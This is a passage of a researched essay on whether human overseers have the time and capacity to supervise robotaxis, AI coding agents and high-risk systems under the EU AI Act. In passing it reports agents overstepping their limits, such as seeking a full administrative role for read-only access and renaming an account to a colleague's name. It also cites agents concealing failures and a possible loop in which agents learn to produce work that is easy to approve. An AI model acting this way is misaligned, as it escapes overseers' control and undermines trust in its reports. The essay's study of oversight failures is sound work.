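Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) compared Waymo's 70 workers with its 3,000 robotaxis, which makes about 43 cars per worker. Waymo withheld its actual staffing ratio as confidential. The 3,000 includes cars that are parked or charging, and if a third of them were off the road, each worker would support about 29. The workers also do different jobs. Some requests only require checking whether a car is clean or occupied, while others require working out a path around an obstacle, and workers may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

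Waymo's other figures imply a rough upper limit on the ordinary workload. The company provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, an average of about 2,400 an hour. For 70 workers to stay below 70% utilisation, the average trip could take no more than about 74 seconds of worker time. The limit would be lower at busy hours unless Waymo put more people on duty.

In his report, Markey criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its workers abroad, who make up about half the total. A delay of a tenth of a second would matter a great deal if these workers were driving, but it matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, and hardly at all if the request has already waited ten minutes in a queue. Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time from request to answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". It gave no figure for the slowest answers, which could take much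 longer than the average.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two months before Waymo wrote that letter, its remote workers faced a surge in demand. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it began deploying its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the December outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

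The details are in a filing by Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Both were submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
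| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
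| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called Waymo about Grant Avenue ten minutes earlier is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most of its reports of trouble with automated vehicles |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo had to retrieve the rest manually. The company notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

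The backlog is hard to explain from the figures Waymo has released. Seventy workers who took 20 seconds per answer could handle 12,600 requests an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. Perhaps each answer took much longer, only a few workers were certified for this type of request, or the same cars sent repeated requests. Fewer people may also have been on duty that Saturday. Waymo said in January that the surge caused the delay, but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the number of stalled cars. Three weeks later, Waymo released the number of stops, but not the number of requests or the length of the waits.

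A second queue formed on the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to it, which lasted five minutes on average and two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city's 911 centre received about 40% more calls than usual that day, so Waymo's backlog took up dispatchers' time when they were already busier than normal. Waymo had warning of this problem from an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

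### Whether a stopped car can wait

The companies argue that their vehicles don't need an immediate answer from a remote worker. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if no one ever responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox says its workers don't have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. Waymo reports that its software resolves the vast majority of questions itself before anyone answers.

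This is convincing as a claim about collisions. A car that brakes for a pedestrian on its own doesn't need a remote worker for the most urgent decision, much as an automatic safety system relieves a reactor's operators. Neither Waymo's nor the city's account of the power cut mentions a collision caused by a remote worker's late answer. Relying on workers thousands of miles away to prevent crashes would make the safety case far worse.

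But a car that is safe for its passengers can still endanger other people. The ambulance that encountered a disabled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo at 5:28 pm and called again at 5:55 to ask when its crew would arrive. The patient's medical condition determined how long they could wait, and no design feature of the car could extend that time. Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven places, delaying one of them for 41 minutes.

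The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and staff were probably too busy to report them all. Human drivers also cause jams in blackouts, and the city acknowledges that it can't always separate the effects of the automated cars from those of the power cut, and that it didn't design its records to do so.

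In its letter to Markey, Waymo emphasises that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice. But Waymo had earlier told the commission that cars asking for confirmation at a dark signal wait until a worker deals with the request, so for at least this type of question, the car needed an answer before it could move. Stopping in the middle of a junction is therefore a safe fallback only while nobody else needs to use the junction.

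Other drivers can usually get around one stopped robotaxi, but several may fill the road. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so a worker might have to free them in a particular order. This is hard to do if the worker sees each car as a separate request. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal the problem.

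Quick answers can also be wrong. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all claimed that their software would reject dangerous advice. This case is a reason to test the accuracy of answers during a surge, when workers are under pressure to hurry, although we can't infer from one case how often the software fails to reject dangerous advice.

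### What Waymo changed, and how to plan for a surge

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The software was working as designed, but the design included a habit of asking for help that suited a small fleet. Waymo's changes deal with both the software and the management:

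1. It can now mark a region as having a power cut. Cars there receive this information and ask fewer questions about dark signals.
2. An internal alert sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner.
3. It has created a triage system for operational problems and given the people who answer its emergency line more training.

The first change probably helps most, because it removes the unnecessary requests instead of answering them faster, but it only applies to power cuts. An earthquake could put rubble on the roads, close bridges and disrupt mobile networks, each of which would raise different questions. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Cummings, who had added waiting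 to the fan-out formula, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

An early alert is useful only if managers can then reduce demand. Zoox monitors how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they have too much to do, much as air traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground. Limiting the number of cars works best before a surge. In San Francisco, most of the reports of trouble came after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars already on the streets still had to get out of the way. Triage can move a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front of the queue, but only if somebody knows about the ambulance, and dispatchers can't tell them while on hold.

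To plan for a surge in requests, a company could estimate how many cars one event might affect, how long each request takes to handle, and how long a stopped car can wait before it causes harm. If all 829 cars in San Francisco had needed one minute of help at the same moment, 70 workers would have taken about 12 minutes to help them all. Helping every car within two minutes would take about 415 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. No company is likely to pay for that, so the cars have to be able to clear a junction and park without remote help. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a hearing in March 2026 to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of workers to cars, how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would increase its capacity.

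Some cars need a person on site. In December, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand, and emergency workers moved some of them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of power in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. A remote worker can't move a car with a flat battery, however quickly they respond, so the number of recovery crews also limits how many robotaxis a city can safely have on its streets.

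## Reviewing the work of AI agents

Software agents give people much more to read than robotaxis, which send their remote workers short questions about the road. An *AI agent* of this kind is a language model connected to tools. It plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug may get back changes to a dozen files, and the agent may also have run commands, downloaded software and deleted files that appeared to be unused. The operator becomes a reviewer who has to catch the agent's mistakes, and is often the same person who set the task and wants it done.

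### Before, during and after a run

A reviewer can approve an agent's actions beforehand, watch it work, or inspect the results.

| When | What the reviewer does | What limits the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Approves or refuses a command or a plan | The number of requests, and the attention available for each |
| During | Follows the agent's log and stops it if it goes wrong | Reading speed, sustained attention, and the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm |
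| After | Reads the changed code, runs it or looks at test results | The amount of material, and whether anyone can still undo the damage |

Approving an agent's actions beforehand gives the reviewer the most control, but the agent waits at every request, so slow answers cancel much of the benefit of using it. Watching the agent work doesn't delay it, but its log may grow faster than anyone can read. If an agent writes 1,000 words a minute and its reviewer reads 240, a ten-minute run takes more than 40 minutes to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways such systems can fail, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Inspecting the results afterward lets the reviewer work at their own pace, but it is too late to prevent mistakes such as publishing a password.

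In principle, a person supervising AI agents often has time to step in before an error causes a visible failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person would have had to pick out that evidence from everything else in the log, so we can't infer from these figures how many failures human review would have prevented. A language model annotated the runs, and the study didn't include successful runs, which may contain false signs of trouble.

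### How many reviewers a company needs

A company can estimate its staffing with one formula:

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review / (60 × target utilisation)

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and it sends 10% of these actions to human reviewers, who need three minutes for each one. That makes 120 reviews and 360 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy six people without a pause. At 70% utilisation, the threshold that Eurocontrol uses for air traffic controllers, the company would need nine people.

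If an operation has only five reviewers, a manager can get them through all the requests by cutting the time per review from three minutes to 90 seconds. But reviewers may have needed the full three minutes to open the folder and see what a command would delete. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous, and reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones in three minutes but only 50% in 90 seconds. The shorter reviews would then raise the number of dangerous requests approved from one in every 1,000 requests to one in every 400.

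| | Three minutes per request | 90 seconds per request | Three minutes, half as many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Reviewers needed | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Dangerous actions missed in eight hours | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 to 2.9 |

The formula includes review time but not how many dangerous actions reviewers catch, so it gives the same answer whether they save time by working more efficiently or by being careless. Reviewers may become more efficient if, for example, the screen lists the files that a command would delete. The last column shows another way to manage with five people, which is to send them fewer requests. If the company drops only harmless requests, it misses no more dangerous actions than before, but if it drops requests at random, it misses more than if it had hurried its reviewers.

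Short review times also affect how people experience the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These are the participants' own impressions, so they don't show which approach finds more errors.

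### What 17 developers said they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most used agents every day, and 12 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some listed things it must never delete. Many agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched a run, perhaps because the small tasks finished quickly. When an agent went wrong, one developer found it easier to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again than to correct it partway through.

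The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, which was hard because they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while working out how the code worked in order to make a very small change, something like a font size. Corrections also created more reviewing, since an agent that fixes one problem may change other parts of the code. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and needs three rounds of correction, a developer who rereads all of it after each round spends 80 minutes. The "minutes per review" in the staffing formula should therefore include every round.

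The developers coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

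These shortcuts save time, but each can fail. An agent may depart from its plan. If it wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying shortcut, because developers are least able to notice mistakes there. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

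Some developers were more careful when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on this developer to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews like these show that developers take shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. The participants were experienced developers at well-funded companies, using mid-2025 agents on small tasks. Reviewing may be harder for people who have less experience or whose agents work for hours.

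### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

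The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of this growth. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI tools, using coworkers in the same month as a control, and estimated that adoption multiplied pull requests by about 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

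| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | About 200 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's reviewers did more work than before and still fell behind. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 by the end. On the same scale, the number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading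 carefully and finding nothing wrong, but the approval alone is not evidence of a careful reading.

The merge rate drifted down by six percentage points, which He et al. describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Quality may therefore have held up, but both measures are weak. More lenient reviewing can keep the merge rate flat, and neither measure captures undiscovered bugs. He et al. conclude only that they see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

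Reviewers at this company did more than just approve AI-written code. After the target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from people, although reviewers merged all five agents' work faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, projects approved work by people with little ownership of the code faster and with less scrutiny than work by core members.

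How much one person submits may matter more than whether AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout.

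### What a 97% approval rate means

Approval requests are shorter than pull requests but arrive more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People can learn to approve without reading when requests are usually harmless, much as nurses learn to distrust a monitor that often gives false alarms.

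A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, though. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 995 of them, or 99.5%, while someone who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. A reviewer who approves 970 may have refused all five dangerous requests and 25 unhelpful ones, or refused 30 harmless requests and approved all five dangerous ones. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know which requests were dangerous.

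Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can refuse. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Their settings are a better sign that they are tired of approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

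Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

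The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but not why more than four in five testers missed the command early on. They may not have read carefully even at the start. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing approval requests with the automated check as the default for many customers in August 2026. Still, even if developers at work caught dangerous commands five times as often as the testers did early on, they would miss about 15% of them.

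### Whether agents make their reviewers worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents, as companies now design them, erode the abilities that people need to oversee them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than a person can follow, and the person is also trying to get their own work done.
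2. Under this load, people fall back on quick habits such as skimming, trusting fluent text and approving by default.
3. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill and judgement they need to recognise a mistake.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may come to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens oversight further.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no experiment of its own. The first two steps have reasonable support, including the interview study with developers, which Passi co-wrote, and Anthropic's independent test. The third is Bainbridge's old argument about lost skills. Mitchell and colleagues support it with studies of earlier automation and of chatbot users, such as an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The tasks in these studies differ greatly from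 reviewing commands. To show a lasting effect on reviewers, researchers would have to test how well the same people detect problems before and after months of work with agents.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop in the fourth step as a possibility. They cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures. This evidence makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that tired reviewers' approvals have made any agent harder to oversee.

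Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design more deliberate approval steps, and employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and have them practise without AI. They also want reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Evidence that oversight is failing doesn't establish that these changes would fix it, and many of the ideas come from research on other kinds of work, so companies would have to test them on people who review agents. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that tracking how long reviewers take is a form of workplace surveillance.

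They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers adapted over time by producing more with AI. The typical reviewer adapted to the extra load mostly by approving more pull requests without comment.

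### Reducing what people have to review

Companies can reduce their reliance on a reviewer's attention in several ways, most of which change one of the quantities in the staffing example.

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more consequential approvals | The share of actions that people review | The selection rule leaves out a dangerous action |
| Restricted permissions | The number of dangerous actions an agent can take | The agent needs the permission for its work |
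| Reversible actions | The harm from a missed error | Nobody notices in time, or the effect has spread |
| Automated first review | The share that people review | It misses the same errors as a person |
| Random sampling | The share that people review | The sample contains none of the rare errors |
| Planted errors | Knowledge of how much reviewers catch | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |

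Asking for fewer approvals helps most when each one covers a complete piece of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest *batch review*, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. A reviewer can then see when three edits that each look harmless add up to a bad change. Batching only suits actions that can wait, so a command that wipes a database still needs its own approval.

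Reviews can also differ in depth. Conklin and colleagues, whose submarine alert system would adjust to the technician's workload, propose four levels. The system can handle an item by itself, prompt a person to check its riskiest step, request a full audit, or pass the item to specialists ashore. In the staffing example, spending ten minutes on each of the 20 most serious requests and 30 seconds on each of the other 100 would take 250 minutes of reviewers' combined time each hour instead of 360. The company would need six reviewers instead of nine, and the most serious requests would get more than three times as much attention. This works only if the company can identify those 20 requests.

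Restricted permissions don't depend on anyone noticing an error. If an agent can read a customer database but not change it, no reviewer has to spot the command that would delete it. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An agent without the power to grant that role could not have done this, even if the reviewer wasn't paying attention. But restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability requires configuration and that network access breaks the agent's isolation, so busy teams may grant broad permissions instead.

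When an agent's action can be undone, people have time to find a mistake afterwards. Claude Code's automated check skips edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review them later with version control, software that records every change. This is sensible for code that nobody has released yet, but many failures affect more than the project's files. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. In their own sample, restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated a faulty plan or policy after the restore.

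### Checking after a machine has checked

An automated first review can greatly reduce the number of requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick filter flags actions that might be dangerous, and a language model then examines those more carefully. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, adding the language model cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The filter and model together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 10% to 30%.

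The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that adding a human reviewer after the automated check may help little. The automated check stopped 937 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers had caught only six of those 116, so adding them would have raised the total to 943. They caught 14% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the automated check missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. People who receive only a few doubtful requests might read them more carefully than the testers did, but a company would have to test that.

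A human check adds most when the person has information that the machine lacks. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the automated check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code, but they know what they meant. An approval request could therefore be a question about the effect, such as whether the user wants to delete 14 branches from a shared server. This is easier to answer than a request to approve a line of code.

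Reviewers can check results independently by running the program, opening the changed file or looking in the database. They learn less from the agent's summary, which may contain the same mistakes as its work. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automated check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Showing human reviewers the command and its effects before the explanation could give them similar protection. Mitchell and colleagues would go further and have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

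Tests are an independent check only if someone other than the agent has decided what to test for. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought people could stop reading agents' code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That may be possible for a small, well-defined function, but tests that cover security, maintenance and every unusual input are much harder to write. If an agent writes code in a language the reviewer doesn't know, and also writes the tests and the summary, the reviewer has almost nothing to check the code against.

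Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sound advice if the reviewer has time to investigate, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that adding another approval button would not be enough.

### Planting errors to measure detection

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some, as Anthropic's vendor did. A company could do the same in daily work:

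1. Prepare requests that look dangerous but can't do any harm, and mix them with real ones.
2. Record whether the reviewer refuses each one and how long they take.
3. Tell the reviewer the result soon afterwards.
4. Compare detection by type of error, time of day and the number of requests already answered.

The third step may itself improve performance, as feedback did for Mackworth's observers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers who are punished for misses instead may protect themselves by refusing too much.

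Planting only a few errors reveals little about how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers catch all of the first 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that they miss no more than 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 planted errors. In the staffing example, planting two errors an hour would produce 16 in an eight-hour shift, so the test would take 19 shifts and add about 2% to the reviewers' work.

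Planting errors also changes the work it measures. In the same example, one real request in 200 is dangerous, and adding one planted request for every 60 real ones makes dangerous-looking requests more than four times as common. Reviewers may pay more attention as a result, which helps while the planting continues, but the company can't assume they will do as well after it stops. The planted errors must also resemble the mistakes agents make. A reviewer who spots a command to erase the whole disk may still approve one that deletes the wrong customer's records.

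Tests of this kind should play a larger part in evaluating agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and warned against assuming that a system has human oversight just because an operator is present. Showing that people can supervise a system requires studies with human participants, which their collection doesn't include. Software companies could start by planting bugs in pull requests. If the company He and colleagues studied had planted the same kinds of bugs before and after its reviewers' load doubled, it would know whether they were still reading the code they approved without comment.

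## Who must make human oversight feasible

A software company can decide for itself how much code each reviewer has to check, but the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help run the electricity supply. The duty falls partly on the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and partly on the *deployer*, which uses it. Neither has an explicit duty to show that the overseer has enough time and capacity to do the job.

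### What the AI Act asks of the provider

The provider's main duty is in Article 14. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

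1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse that output;
5. stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 does not limit the number of cases one person may handle or require the provider to measure how long overseers take or how many errors they catch. The second item, awareness of automation bias, also offers limited protection. People who know about the bias can still have it, and Endsley's research, described earlier, found that people judge their own situation awareness poorly.

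Article 14 sets a staffing number only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but if the same blurred photograph misleads them both, the figure could be close to 20%. Police and border authorities may be exempt where the law considers a second check disproportionate.

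The word "effectively" could reasonably be read to cover time already, because a stop button is useless if nobody can press it before the harm occurs. But providers and regulators would still have to argue about how much time is enough. Lawmakers can be more specific. For example, the American airliner certification law passed after the 737 MAX accidents calls for realistic pilot response times.

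According to *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider should also, where appropriate, build in operating limits that the AI system cannot override. This remedy doesn't depend on the overseer's speed.

### What it asks of the deployer

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Article 26 doesn't define "support", which could include enough colleagues and time. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It remains free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

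Human oversight can become impossible even when both the provider and the employer appear to comply. In an invented example, a provider sells software that rejects unsuitable job applications and instructs employers to have a trained recruiter review every rejection. In the provider's own trials, a proper review took four minutes. At one employer, the software rejects 600 applications a day, and the employer assigns two trained recruiters with full authority to reverse its decisions. If each does nothing else for seven hours a day, they have 84 seconds per application. Four-minute reviews would take 40 hours a day, which would require six recruiters working without a pause, or nine if each spent 70% of the seven hours reviewing.

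The provider can point to its instructions, and the employer to its trained recruiters. But the provider could have prevented the problem by including the four minutes in its instructions, since the employer would then have had a legal duty to allow them. The provider has a commercial incentive to leave the figure out, because software that needs nine reviewers is harder to sell than software that seems to need two.

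### What the companies have to write down

The Act requires several documents that could contain evidence about the overseer's task. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must describe the system's oversight measures, accuracy and known risks. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs.

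Some deployers also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, lists them as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how often they will use the system and how they will carry out the oversight measures, and must send the results to the authorities. The employer in the example would probably not have to do this. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt, although an operator there may have only minutes to respond.

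Describing oversight does not show that it works. A deployer can truthfully write that "a trained officer reviews each case" without mentioning that the officer reviews 300 a day. Regulators could learn much more if deployers included a few measurements in these descriptions.

| Information | Who can supply it | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first sign of an error until the harm | Provider, with the deployer's knowledge of the setting | Instructions for use |
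| Time that reviewers need, including the slowest cases | Provider, from tests with representative reviewers | Technical documentation and instructions |
| Cases per reviewer in the busiest hour | Deployer | Fundamental rights assessment, where the law requires one |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Provider before sale, deployer in use | Technical documentation, then the deployer's monitoring records |
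| What the system does if nobody responds | Provider | Instructions for use |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and offers a template for documenting who oversees a system and how. In its example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the oversight arrangement includes the time allocated for reviewing the tool's output, but someone still has to check that this time is enough.

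### When the duties begin

As of October 2026, Articles 14 and 26 did not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

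| Type of high-risk system | Start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling identical units, and the new duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

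The European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards and guidance. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on the requirements in Articles 14 and 26, but the amendment sets no deadline for them. If the standards and guidelines only repeat that oversight must be effective, companies will be no closer to knowing how many cases a reviewer can handle.

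The same amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training.

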